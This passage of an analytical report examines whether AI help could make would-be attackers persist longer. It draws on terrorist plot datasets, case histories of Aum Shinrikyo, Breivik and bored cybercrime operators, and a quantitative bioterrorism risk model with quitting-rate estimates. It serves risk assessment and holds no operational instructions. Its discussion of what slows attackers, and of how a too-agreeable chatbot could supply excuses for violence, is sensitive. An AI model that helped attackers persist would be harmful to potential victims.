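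Keith's account has limits, but it is better evidence of a change of mind than a much larger collection of thwarted shootings. He had the weapon and had reached the target, and he doesn't mention police or informants when explaining why he stopped.

### What the plot datasets count

Datasets of terrorist plots cover many more cases. Jensen and colleagues built one, PIRUS-Plots (named after Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States), which contains 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the US from 1990 to 2021. Of these, 232 were financial, such as sending money to a terrorist organisation. The other 1,201 were plots against people or property, and 674 of them aimed to kill or injure at least four people.

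In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad, dating from 1987 to October 2010. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if the plotters never carried it out, or if they tried but killed none of their targets and did no significant damage. His sources were press reports, government statements and court records.

| Outcome | PIRUS-Plots (1,201 plots) | Dahl (176 plots) |
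|---|---|---|
| Attackers used their weapons | 43% | Left out unless the attack did little harm |
| Others stopped the plot | About 50% | 128 (73%) |
| Attempt failed | About 8% | 15 (9%) |
| Plotters called it off | No separate category | 9 (5%) |
| Unknown or disputed | None reported | 24 (14%) |

Unlike PIRUS-Plots, Dahl therefore records abandonment as an outcome. Jensen and colleagues are inconsistent about how they would classify an abandoned plot. Their list of variables counts it as a failure, but in reporting their results they define a failed attack as one in which the plotters tried to use a weapon and it went wrong, which excludes anyone who gave up beforehand. Even if every failure in the dataset were an abandonment, there would be only about 100 in 32 years.

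Dahl's nine cases don't give a good estimate of how often plotters quit because, as he notes, people rarely find out about plots that the plotters called off. One of the nine, Saajid Badat, agreed to blow up an airliner at the same time as the shoe bomber Richard Reid but then backed out. Another, Iyman Faris, considered destroying the Brooklyn Bridge but rejected the idea. The public learned of these decisions because the authorities caught both men.

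Some of the 128 plots that Dahl calls thwarted may also have been given up, or never properly begun, before police made any arrests. One of his case studies of a foiled plot is the Lackawanna Six, a group of Yemeni-Americans from near Buffalo, New York, who attended an al-Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan in the spring of 2001. Four of them left before the six-week course ended. When police arrested the group in September 2002, they were not planning an attack, and Dahl writes that most of them appear to have turned away from violence after coming home.

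A count of abandoned plots can also include too much. Dahl quotes the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins, who says terrorists constantly talk about operations and are partly fantasising when they do. If every such conversation counted as a plot, almost all plots would end in abandonment, and the abandonment rate would mean very little. A useful count has to specify how much a person must do before dropping the idea counts as quitting. PIRUS-Plots requires one concrete step, which is a sensible place to start.

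Two other well-known collections have the same gap. Jensen and colleagues criticise radicalisation research for concentrating on people who attacked, citing the 2014 study of lone actors by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert as an example. Such data can show how attackers behaved beforehand, but not how many people behaved the same way and then stopped. The American Terrorism Study, which Brent Smith and colleagues compiled, includes only people and events that led to a federal indictment after an FBI investigation. Smith and two other researchers used it to examine the order and timing of preparations in 88 far-right incidents between 1980 and 2002. They found that successful attacks tended to involve vulnerable targets, conventional weapons and people acting alone.

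### How long recorded plots last

PIRUS-Plots gives some idea of how long plotters keep going. Jensen and colleagues found that the time from choosing a target to the attack or arrest averaged between one and two years. In the most recent decade, however, 90% of plots took less than a year, and some took only a few weeks.

These figures don't measure persistence, because they cover only people who continued until they attacked or were caught, and omit those who quit. They also leave out whatever each person did before choosing a target. An arrest ends the observation, so we can't tell how much longer the plotter would have continued.

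Recent plots are short mostly because plotters have shifted from explosives to guns. Explosives featured in nearly half of plots in the 2000s but in less than a third between 2011 and 2021, while the share involving guns nearly doubled. Guns are easy to get in the United States, and many plotters already own them. Jensen and colleagues write that most perpetrators of recent mass casualty crimes did little more than pick a target and get a weapon. Over the same period, the share of plots that failed in the attempt fell from about 16% to about 6%.

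This looks like weapon substitution on a large scale, although we can't tell from the figures whether any individual switched. The people who planned shootings in the 2010s may have been different people from those who planned bombings a decade earlier. If they chose guns to avoid the work of making a bomb, effort matters a great deal, but it matters when people choose a method rather than when they are halfway through a project. The only sign of such a barrier in the dataset would be a shortage of difficult plots.

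The shortage has other possible causes. Difficult plots take longer and involve more suspicious activity, so the police have more chances to discover them, and plotters may prefer guns for that reason. Jensen and colleagues found that plots involving hard-to-acquire weapons or well-protected targets were much less likely to succeed. In the willingness formula, a difficult weapon raises the effort and the risk and lowers the chance of success, and these three effects cannot be separated using plot records.

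### Plots that leave no record

Unrecorded plots could easily outnumber recorded ones. Dahl writes that there are undoubtedly more foiled plots that the public knows nothing about, and a plot that someone dropped in private is even harder to discover. No one knows the real ratio, but if there were ten unrecorded plots for every recorded one, the public record would contain only about 9% of all plots.

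No one can say how many of the missing plots were abandoned. Some may have failed unnoticed, and the authorities may have dealt with others in secret. One of Dahl's cases shows how much the record depends on the plotter's own behaviour. In 1999 James Kenneth Gluck sent a letter to judges in Colorado threatening biological warfare. The letter led police to search his home in Florida, where they found materials for making the poison ricin. If he had lost interest and thrown everything away instead of writing to the judges, there would have been no case to record.

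An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 people start planning attacks that take a year to prepare. Each month, 10% of those still working quit in private and police arrest another 2%. By the end of the year, about 650 have quit, police have arrested 130, and 220 have attacked. A dataset built from arrests and attacks would contain 350 plots and no abandonments. Anyone relying on it would conclude that plotters never give up, even though about two-thirds did.

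Suppose that AI assistance halves the rate of quitting to 5% a month and changes nothing else. About 420 people attack and police arrest 165, so the dataset grows from 350 plots to 585 but still contains no abandonments. Researchers would see many more plots and might well conclude that extremism had become more popular. They could not use existing plot records to detect even a very large effect of AI on persistence.

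The missing cases also affect risk estimates. GovAI's model of bioterrorism requires an estimate of the share of people who would try to make a virus in a given year, and past attempts are the natural evidence for it. If most attempts end quietly, the public record makes attempts seem rarer than they are and the people behind them seem more determined. Correcting only the number of attempts would exaggerate the danger, because many of the people added to the count would have quit. But they would also be a large group whom AI might persuade or help to continue.

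Better data would have to come from people who gave up on an attack. Interviewers could ask former extremists whether they ever took a concrete step towards one, how many hours they spent on it and what happened in the week they stopped. Simi and Windisch have shown that former extremists will talk for hours about serious violence. But few would have a reason to admit to a crime nobody knows about, so even a careful study would probably undercount the people who stopped.

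### Which barriers AI could affect

AI can do least to weaken the preference for fighting face to face, because making a distant attack easier does nothing for someone who wants to feel another person's fear.

Moral apprehension also looks fairly resistant to AI assistance, at least when it comes late. Even if an AI had done all of Keith's preparation, he would still have stood in the church looking at the people he was about to kill. An AI could have more influence earlier. Simi and colleagues explain moral apprehension as a failure of moral disengagement, in which people excuse violence by dehumanising the victims, playing down the consequences or spreading the blame. A chatbot that agrees too readily could supply those excuses. The experiments on sycophancy make this believable, but feeling surer of being right in a quarrel is very different from accepting a massacre.

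A chatbot could also strengthen the barriers. Simi and colleagues advise against arguing with extremists about ideology, because arguing may make them more attached to it. They recommend drawing attention to the hypocrisy and backstabbing in extremist groups and to the innocence of potential victims. A chatbot could do this patiently and in private with someone who would never speak to a counsellor.

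The two barriers that depend on a group are more vulnerable to AI. A group that forbids mass violence, or wastes its energy on infighting, restrains only its members, and AI could make it easier to work without a group. That would add to a trend that began before modern chatbots appeared. Lone actors accounted for 38% of the crimes in PIRUS-Plots in the 1990s and 71% between 2011 and 2021.

Acting alone also has disadvantages for the attacker. Jensen and colleagues found that people who radicalised in a clique, a small and isolated set of associates, were 5.5 times as likely as people without one to move on to violent crime rather than make vague threats and do nothing. If a clique works by reassuring its members or sharing the work, an AI might partly replace it through encouragement or delegation. If it works because members fear looking weak in front of their friends, an AI is a poor substitute.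 No one has yet separated these explanations.

AI would most clearly help people whose obstacle is a lack of time. Suppose a project needs 400 hours of work from someone who, like Richard, has a job and a family and can spare four hours a week. It would take 100 weeks, and if 5% of such people quit each week, fewer than 1% would finish. If an AI did half the work, the project would take 50 weeks and about 8% would finish. Someone with 40 free hours a week would need only ten weeks without AI, and the same help would raise the completion rate from 60% to 77%. Delegating work to AI therefore makes the greatest relative difference to busy people who still want to go on. It would make no difference to someone like Toby, who had found something he cared about more.

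## Tedium and failure in long illegal projects: case histories

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried for about four years to make biological weapons and never succeeded. The work began in 1990 and included failed attacks on the imperial family and an American naval base, according to a blog's reading notes, *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2021). Its chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, did work. Members used it in 1994 and again in March 1995, when they killed 12 people on the Tokyo subway and injured more than 5,000.

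Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the cult was rich and, according to Rosenau (2001) in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had dedicated people working on it. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, an article from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the biological programme had received far less attention than the chemical attacks, presumably because so little information was available.

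The cult seems to have lacked knowledge and skill more than persistence. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, its scientists did not know that what they released in one series of attacks was harmless. People who don't know why an attempt failed can repeat it for years without getting closer to success. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) covers the launch of Danzig's report, where he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Some of the knowledge the scientists lacked was therefore tacit. An AI that only encouraged them would have changed little, because they were already willing to continue, but one that correctly explained their failures could have been much more dangerous.

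The two shortages are hard to separate completely, though. Mistakes can come from ignorance, but also from tired or bored people who stop checking their work. Former members might not know which was the cause, and prisoners recalling events from long before have reasons to play down their competence.

The cult's turn to sarin is the best-known example of weapon substitution. OODA Loop attributes it to frustration and describes chemical attack as the less arduous method. In the willingness formula, sarin required less effort and also gave people with the cult's training a better chance of success. Either reason would have been enough to explain the switch. The cult had also looked into nuclear and radiological weapons, so it was never committed to one method. A study limited to biological weapons would have missed the mass murder the cult went on to commit with sarin.

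### What a group can do that a loner cannot

Several things kept Aum going that a lone actor would lack. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that members had a duty to hasten Armageddon, so each setback was a delay in a sacred task. Members living in the cult's communes heard little from outsiders who might have weakened their beliefs, and the cult suppressed dissent. A scientist who privately thought the biological work was hopeless would have had trouble saying so and even more trouble leaving.

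The cult also separated the decision to continue from the work. Asahara could order another attempt without working in the laboratory, and the people who worked there were not free to end the project. A loner has to decide whether to start again just after watching months of his or her own work fail.

A loner who delegated to AI could be in something like Asahara's position, making the decisions while software did much of the tedious work. But software would be a poor substitute for the social pressure in Aum or the PIRUS-Plots cliques, because nobody asks a chatbot user why they have stopped. Aum had both social pressure and division of labour, so the interviews cannot show which did more to keep it going.

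One cult is also very little to generalise from, and Aum's fame makes its persistence look typical. According to *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a bibliography on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, writers who discount the threat of such attacks cite Aum's difficulties, while those who take it seriously also cite Aum. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, observes that the cult remains the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers.

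### Breivik's shrinking plan

Anders Behring Breivik acted alone. On 22 July 2011 he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo's government quarter and then shot dead 69 more at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. Hemmingby (2019), in *Terrorists and Targets*, reconstructs his decisions from police interviews, court transcripts and official reports. Hemmingby and Tore Bjørgo also wrote a book about the case using 220 hours of interviews with Breivik, according to Times Higher Education.

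The court that convicted Breivik concluded that he had been strongly goal-oriented since 2006. That year he moved back in with his mother and spent much of his time playing an online game. He started writing a political compendium, which became more extreme as he wrote. His first documented practical preparations date from 2009. In the autumn of 2010 he began looking for a farm to rent, and from then on he kept falling further behind.

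| | What Breivik planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Three bombs and three shootings, later three bombs and one shooting | One bomb and one shooting |
| Finding a farm | In time to attack in early April 2011 | He moved in in May |
| Preparing the bombs | Three or four weeks for all three | About three times as long for one |
| Time of the explosion | 10.00 | 15.25 |

He took three times as long as he had expected to produce a third of what he had wanted, about a ninth of the planned rate. His bank accounts were empty by late April, before he had moved to the farm, and he relied on credit cards after that. At his trial he said that his original plan had failed "again and again", at least 20 or 30 times, and that he had spent a lot of time adapting.

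Breivik changed some of his plans for reasons other than difficulty. *Terrorist Target Selection*, an article on the case, reports that he had more than 65 potential targets in mind, but only about a third ever featured in a concrete plan. Hemmingby found that most of the others were not important enough to Breivik, and some may have been just passing remarks to the police. The fall from 65 targets to two is therefore poor evidence of an effort barrier. His decision to build one bomb instead of three is much better evidence, because he was still aiming for three when he moved to the farm and gave up on the other two only at the end of June.

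Breivik also lacked knowledge. He had not done military service, had little experience of shooting, and had known nothing about explosives. Hemmingby argues that persistence made up for much of this. The bomb went off, but even after his long effort Breivik still badly misunderstood how explosions work and wrongly expected it to bring down a government building.

The reason the preparation took so long is less clear. Breivik told the court that manufacturers had made a product less suitable for misuse. If he was right, situational prevention worked as intended by adding effort, and it delayed him by weeks without stopping him. But beginners often misjudge how long a job will take anyway. Without a better-trained person doing the same work for comparison, we can't tell how much of the delay came from the manufacturers' precautions and how much from his inexperience.

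Breivik never quit, so a count of abandoned plots would miss the effect of effort in this case, which was on the scale of the attack. The effect on the number of deaths is unclear. The delays moved the bombing into the Norwegian holiday season, when the government offices were almost empty, and he never built two of the bombs he had planned. But he had first wanted to carry out the shooting at a conference of journalists in early April, or failing that, at a Labour Party convention a week later. He missed both while he was looking for a farm. He then chose the youth camp because it was the best target left, and most of his victims died there.

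### Exhaustion and self-management

Breivik planned to get up at three in the morning on the day of the attacks. He was exhausted after intense preparation and repeated trips between the farm and Oslo, so he decided to sleep longer and got up between seven and eight. Computer problems then delayed him as he tried to distribute his compendium, and he set off the bomb more than five hours late.

Hemmingby doubts this explanation because he finds it odd that someone who had prepared for years would knowingly weaken the attack at the very end. Exhausted people do make bad decisions, so the story could be true. Breivik may instead be covering for poor planning, or for hesitation he doesn't want to admit. Only he knows which is true, and he has reason to give the version that suits him.

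Breivik also said he used meditation to suppress fear and empathy, and he admitted that he deliberately dehumanised the people he planned to kill. He said this helped him stay motivated over a long period. Simi and colleagues would recognise this as moral disengagement, except that Breivik said he practised it on purpose. Hemmingby notes that the direct effect of these exercises is unclear. They may have sustained him, or he may have been committed enough to continue without them.

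Breivik's circumstances also helped. He had made a lot of money selling fake diplomas, lived cheaply with his mother, and had no regular job, so he could give the project all his time, unlike Richard, the extremist with five children and money problems. Breivik chose to work alone because he was afraid that infiltrators would expose him, and he accepted that this would take more effort and make him slower. AI assistance could reduce that extra effort for someone working alone.

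By the summer he was also under pressure to finish. The authorities were preparing to close the street that led to his main target, and his credit card bills would soon be due. Stopping would have left him with debts, no income and little to show for five years of work. The willingness formula compares continuing with a neutral alternative, but for someone in his position the alternative gets worse as the project goes on. A person who has used up their savings may therefore be less likely to quit late in a project, even if the work has become harder.

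All of this relies heavily on Breivik's own account, and Hemmingby describes him as narcissistic and keen to seem professional. Breivik claimed to have studied the government quarter carefully, but he could give very little detail when police pressed him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Norwegian murderer Breivik had planned even more sweeping attack* reported that he told the court he had dropped plans for two of the bombs partly because they risked killing too many "innocents". His other reason was that he couldn't produce enough explosives. The timeline fits the second reason better, since he kept working towards three bombs until he ran out of time.

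### Boredom in cybercrime

Neither Aum nor Breivik gave up on killing people. Research on cybercrime is the best source of clear examples of people who abandoned an illegal project because it bored them. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, studies the people who keep criminal services running. Many of them ran booters, websites that charge to knock someone else's website or internet connection offline.

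The researchers held eleven interview sessions with people who ran or maintained booters. They recruited them by posting requests on the services' websites and chat channels, and asked in detail what the work involved and how people felt about it. They labelled the recurring themes in the interviews and searched for the same themes in hundreds of chat channels and in a database of more than 70 million posts from 25 underground forums, some dating back to 2002.

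Researchers who had not set out to study boredom asked people involved in cybercrime how they spent their time, and most of the answers were about tedious maintenance. Booter operators had to keep servers running, find new hosts when a company banned them, and answer complaints from customers who couldn't get the service to work. Forum moderators read through hundreds of messages to remove spam and abuse, often for nothing or for about $20 a month. Others made a living by setting up and maintaining a bank-fraud program that many buyers found too awkward to use. Hardly any of this work earned respect from other hackers, who admire technical skill and tend to notice maintenance only when it fails.

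Dullness was part of the attraction at first. One operator liked the work because it was profitable and ran on "autopilot", so he could smoke cannabis while it earned him money. Another, who left after almost a year, said that he "lost all motivation, and really didn't care anymore". He explained that setting up a booter was easy, but keeping it powerful took all his attention for hours at a time. The two accounts suggest that people can tolerate dull work if they can ignore most of it, but that it wears them out when it demands constant attention.

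The second man abandoned his service without failing or being arrested. He had the knowledge to run it, since he called the technical part easy and had kept the service going for months. But the work was tedious and eventually he no longer wanted to continue, so an effort barrier became a motivational one. Another person wrote in a chat channel that he had owned a network of hijacked computers "but got bored n deleted it".

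People who tire of a boring crime sometimes move to a different one. In the longer workshop version of their paper, Collier and colleagues discuss Marcus Hutchins, a British hacker who ran networks of hijacked computers and a hosting service for criminals. Within a year he was tired of "whiny customers", so he gave up both and concentrated on writing malicious software, which he enjoyed far more. He later moved into legitimate security work. Aum had switched to an easier method, whereas Hutchins moved to work that was harder but less dull. Tedium and difficulty are separate obstacles, and a person with enough skill may accept more difficulty to escape tedium. Collier and colleagues regard Hutchins as an exception because most people in these jobs lack the ability to move up.

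### Do people really leave because they are bored?

*Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers' summary on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, goes further than the examples and describes burnout as a far more likely way out of these communities than the justice system. That is probably true, but it could be true simply because arrests are rare, and the study did not count how many people left for each reason. Its search of the forums could show that people also complained about boredom outside the interviews, but it was not designed to measure how common those complaints were. Some people presumably leave because they get a proper job or a girlfriend, and may find boredom the easiest explanation to give a researcher.

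Attempts to disrupt the trade provide some support. Criminal websites shut down by police and internet companies often soon reappear elsewhere, but Collier and colleagues argue that each closure still gives an administrator another round of repetitive work, and that enough of these will make some of them quit. Their earlier research found the booter market particularly susceptible to this kind of intervention. A few resignations can do a lot of damage because many booters resell capacity from a handful of larger ones. However, closures also raise the risk and reduce the profit, so the market's response does not prove that boredom was responsible.

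An older, economic account of cybercrime treats offenders as people who weigh profit against cost and risk. On this view, money drives the trade and excitement is secondary. The interviews contain some support for this too. The operator on autopilot mentioned profit first, and a satisfied customer on a forum hoped his $40 a day in cryptocurrency would let him quit his job. Collier and colleagues also accept that hacker culture may matter less where established organised crime groups run the services.

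Money and boredom are compatible explanations, however. Millions of people do dull jobs for decades because the pay is good enough, and criminal jobs are no different. Collier and colleagues found that burnout set in after people reached a low ceiling on both money and status. Boredom may therefore make poorly paid criminals leave, while well-paid ones put up with it. This would limit how far the finding applies to organised fraud. Software that did the dull work could then keep people in the trade both by making the hours less tedious and by making each hour pay more.

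Booters, which sell attacks that knock websites offline, show what can happen when someone else takes on the work. Such attacks once came mostly from small groups and political protesters, who had to organise them. Once people could buy an attack for a small fee, a mass market developed, and many customers simply wanted to disconnect an opponent in an online game. These customers probably did not hate anyone more than earlier attackers had. Buying the service spared them both the effort and the need for skill, so the growth of the market can't be credited to either one alone. Still, delegation greatly increased the number of people who committed this crime.

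### From cybercrime to mass violence

These cases show that tedium and failure do not stop everyone who wants to commit mass murder, since Aum and Breivik went on for years, and that people can tire of crime. But we can't use them to estimate how many people would persist through a given amount of work, because of how each case became known. Researchers study Aum and Breivik because they carried out attacks, which selects for persistence. The study of cybercrime drew partly on people who had time to talk about their jobs and on posts that discussed the work, which may select for boredom. Averaging results from the attacks and the cybercrime study would not cancel these errors.

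The motives differ as well. A booter operator earns a little every day and can stop on any day without losing much, but the work never ends. An attacker gets nothing until the project is finished, which should make quitting more likely, but the project has a definite end, which should make quitting less likely. Hatred or religious duty may also keep people working through tedium that a small income would not. Evidence that bored hackers quit is therefore only weak evidence that bored terrorists do.

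For AI, the most important difference between these cases is how much of the work was done on a computer. Almost everything that bored the booter operators was. Collier and colleagues report that these groups had generally not automated this work because they lacked the technical skill. AI agents, which have already appeared in cybercrime, could supply that skill. In Breivik's case, software could have helped with the paperwork for his company, the search for a farm and the computer problems on the last morning, but it could not have done the physical work on the farm or driven back and forth to Oslo. Most of Aum's failures happened in laboratories or during attacks, where an AI could only have given advice.

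How much an AI raises the completion rate depends on how much of the work is digital. In the earlier invented project, which takes 52 weeks and loses 5% of people each week, about 7 people in 100 finish without AI. If 90% of the work is digital and an AI does all of it, only about five weeks remain and 77 in 100 finish, eleven times as many. If only 20% is digital and the AI does all of that, almost 42 weeks remain and 12 in 100 finish, less than twice as many as without AI. The figure of 12 would be higher if good advice meant fewer failed attempts, and lower if people found the physical work harder to bear than the digital work.

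## Expert estimates of how long attackers would persist

We can't calculate a quitting rate from case histories, so anyone estimating the risk from lone actors has to assume one. In 2025, Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated this rate for a model of how likely a lone actor is to cause an epidemic. He also estimated how many people would start such a project and how AI might change that number.

### A model of lone-actor epidemics

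Righetti's model covers attacks in which one to five people, without direction from an organisation or a state, make and release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. For each of three groups of people, the model multiplies five quantities:

annual chance of an epidemic = A × L × O × R × E

- A is the number of people in the group who could afford the equipment.
- L is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, given the effort they are willing to put in.
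- O is the share of those who would also manage it in the real world, where suppliers or the police might stop them.
- R, which Righetti calls the "radicalization rate", is the share who would actually try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which he puts at 20%.

A sixth quantity, the average number of deaths in such an epidemic, converts the result into expected deaths. Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory. The table shows his central estimates, with an arrow where the AI changes them.

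| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In the AI scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The estimated chance is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. O stays the same because Righetti assumes that better planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the extra people who get that far.

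Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their medians were similar to Righetti's, at 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. They had read a draft containing his figures and reasoning, so anchoring on his numbers may explain part of the agreement.

Persistence is not one of the six quantities. It enters through L, because someone who keeps trying is more likely to succeed.

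### The evidence on quitting

Nobody has tracked would-be bioterrorists to measure how many give up. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to know whether knowledge is the real barrier. Righetti therefore combined several indirect sources.

Rose Hadshar compiled the case studies for Righetti. She read public accounts of 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 14 plots by lone actors, mostly with explosives, and judged how many months each had taken. Reclassifying one of the 13 plots would change that group's share by about eight percentage points. Righetti treats the shares as minimums because many of the plots ended in arrest. But he accepts that the records omit people who quit early, which would make the shares too high.

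Righetti's second source was the 2014 dataset on lone actors by Gill, Horgan and Deckert. It records what attackers did beforehand, such as training with firearms, but not how many months they spent. He used an AI system to help judge how much effort each activity took. About 80% of attackers had done things that took little effort, 40% things that took somewhat more, and 20% things that took a moderate amount. He matched these levels to one, two and four months, with a question mark after each. The share of attackers halves with each doubling of time, but this depends on those labels. If the levels had taken one, three and nine months, people would be quitting much more slowly.

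The third source, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was what proportion of lone attackers would spend at least a given number of months developing a biological weapon. Since Righetti helped to write the survey, it isn't an independent check on his model. He also reports its results inconsistently, giving about 35% at three months in his main text but 50% in his appendix, which quotes the question.

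Finally, he looked at how long people stick to ordinary goals, such as diets, gym memberships, New Year's resolutions and online courses. He used these only as a rough check, since a terrorist has a harder task than a dieter but may want the result more. The table's figures come from his appendix, except for the last row, which gives his conclusion with its 90% range.

| Share still working after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
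|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots with unconventional weapons | over 46% | over 38% | over 23% | over 8% |
| Lone-actor plots, mostly explosives | over 67% | over 33% | over 7% | over 7% |
| Survey, experts | 50% | 20% | 8% | not given |
| Survey, superforecasters | 50% | 25% | 8% | not given |
| Dieters in a clinical study | under 71% | under 44% | not given | not given |
| New Year's resolutions | under 65% | under 49% | under 48% | not given |
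| Righetti's estimate | 32% (20–60%) | 16% (7–40%) | 8% (2–30%) | 4% (1–20%) |

These are shares of the people who put in at least one month, so the perseverance rate at one month is 100% by definition. (One sentence in Righetti's text starts the count at six weeks, but his table and appendix both start at one month.)

His estimate for three months is lower than every other figure in that column, including two that he regards as minimums. He acknowledges that his curve is towards the faster end of the evidence. Quitters are missing from the records, which is a good reason for a lower estimate, but he doesn't calculate how much lower, so 32% is best read as a judgement. At twelve months his estimate matches the survey.

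If the figures are roughly right, they give some support to the patience objection to Amodei's argument, because more than nine in ten of those who put in a month would stop within a year. But some would stop for reasons other than tedium. The reasons Righetti gives include discouragement, lack of money and arrest, and he suggests that many would leave because easier methods of attack exist.

### A quitting rate that falls with time

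Righetti's estimates fit a very simple formula. If t is the number of months worked, and t is at least 1, then

P(t) = 1/t

The formula P(t) = 1/t, where P(t) is the share of people still persisting after t months, gives 0.33, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.04 at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, almost exactly his figures. Half of the remaining people drop out each time the number of months doubles. To express his uncertainty, he uses the more general P(t) = 1/t^k, with a central estimate of 1 for k and a 90% range of 0.5 to 1.55.

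The invented project from earlier, where 5% of the remaining people quit each week, produces a different curve. Of those who complete the first month, 64% are still working at three months and 9% at twelve. The two curves are close at twelve months, but under Righetti's formula most of the losses come early. His quitting hazard is 1/t per month, so it falls over time. The chance of continuing for another month is 50% after one month of work and 92% after twelve.

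The hazard may fall because people become more committed as they go on, as Breivik perhaps did once he had spent his savings. It may also fall because people differ from the start, and the less determined leave first. The second explanation can produce the formula by itself. If each person had a constant hazard, and those hazards followed an exponential distribution with an average of one per month, the group as a whole would follow 1/t exactly.

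If working on a project makes people more committed to it, someone whom an AI encouraged through the first two months might continue without the AI. But if some people are simply more committed from the start, a person who needed that encouragement would probably quit soon after it stopped. Righetti's evidence fits both explanations.

### More persistence or faster progress

Righetti uses ten hypothetical attackers to show why persistence matters. Eight are willing to work for one month, which allows one attempt and a 10% chance of success. Two are willing to work for three months, which allows three attempts and a 50% chance. On average, 1.8 of the ten succeed. If an AI let people fit three attempts into one month, all ten would have a 50% chance, and five would succeed on average. The average would also be five if the AI didn't speed up the work but persuaded everyone to continue for three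 months, a case Righetti doesn't work through.

The same equivalence appears in his actual estimates. In the survey, the median respondent thought that a science graduate's chance of making the virus was 0.8% after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining these with the perseverance rate requires the share of people who stop in each period. Of those who put in at least a month, 16% stop between three and six months, 8% stop between six and twelve, and 8% last for twelve or more. If nobody succeeds in under three months, the overall success rate is

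0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%

This matches the model's value of 1% for L. More than half of the successes come from the 8% who persist for at least a year.

As an illustration, suppose that an AI doubled everyone's persistence and changed nothing else. Someone who would have stopped after four months now stops after eight, and the share in each of the three periods doubles:

0.32 × 0.8% + 0.16 × 3.5% + 0.16 × 7% ≈ 2%

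Now suppose instead that the AI halved the time required and left persistence alone. People reach the same chances of success after 1.5, 3 and 6 months. Under the formula 1/t, about 33% stop between 1.5 and 3 months, 17% stop between 3 and 6, and 17% last longer, so the total is

0.33 × 0.8% + 0.17 × 3.5% + 0.17 × 7% ≈ 2%

The small differences between the two sums come from rounding. Success depends on the ratio of the time a person works to the time the project needs, so doubling the time worked has the same effect as halving the time needed, whatever the shape of the curve. Researchers therefore cannot tell from success rates alone which of the two changed, and would also need to know how long each person had worked.

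The size of the effect depends on the shape of the curve. With k at the low end of Righetti's range, where people quit slowly, either change would multiply the number of successes by about 1.4. At the high end, it would multiply them by about 2.9. An AI that saves time therefore makes the most difference when people give up quickly. The time it can save is limited, however, because the laboratory procedure takes at least a month to run, according to Righetti.

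The success rates in these calculations are forecasts, and a later exercise gives reason for caution about them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median respondent expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed at three core laboratory tasks in a real trial, but 5% did. The forecast for novices without AI was closer: 12%, compared with an actual 7%. Superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. No comparable test exists for the forecasts of persistence.

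### Which people the AI would have to help

Righetti concludes that only a very capable AI could greatly raise science graduates' success rate. Today's successes come mainly from the few people who are highly persistent. For a large increase, the AI would have to enable people who would otherwise stop after three to six months to succeed within that time.

His figures partly support this. If the AI helped only those who last a year, doubling their chance from 7% to 14% would raise the overall success rate from about 1% to 1.5%. Even if all of them succeeded, the overall rate would be about 8%, less than the 11% in his AI scenario. But he also says that most novices would stop after three to six months, and his table contradicts this. It implies that, of those who put in a month, 68% stop before the third month and only 16% between the third and the sixth. An AI that needed three months to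 make someone competent would be too late to help about two-thirds of them.

The conclusion also takes persistence as fixed. Righetti mentions in his list of the model's parameters that AI could increase motivation, but he leaves that effect out. If an AI taught nobody anything but kept the 16% who stop between three and six months going for a year, their chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 7%, and the overall rate would rise to about 2%. An AI that was mediocre at teaching but good at reassuring people could therefore have the same effect as one that doubled the speed of the work. Righetti's sources contain no evidence on whether any AI could keep people working on a dreary and frightening project for an extra six months.

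He also seems to leave out the perseverance rate when he applies the trial result to the real world. In his imagined trial, science graduates have three months, a budget of $100,000 and a financial incentive to succeed, and AI raises their success rate by ten percentage points. He then adds the full ten points to L for every science graduate in the model. But he estimates that only 32% of would-be attackers who work for a month would continue for three. If the ten points applied only to that 32%, L would rise from 1% to about 4%. That change alone would reduce the annual risk in the AI scenario from about 1.1% to 0.7%.

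The 4% is not clearly a better estimate, because some participants in a trial drop out too. The ten-point gain would already reflect some quitting, and attackers who carried on after three months might gain more. Still, for L to reach 11%, about a third of those who last three months would have to succeed.

### Ability and persistence together

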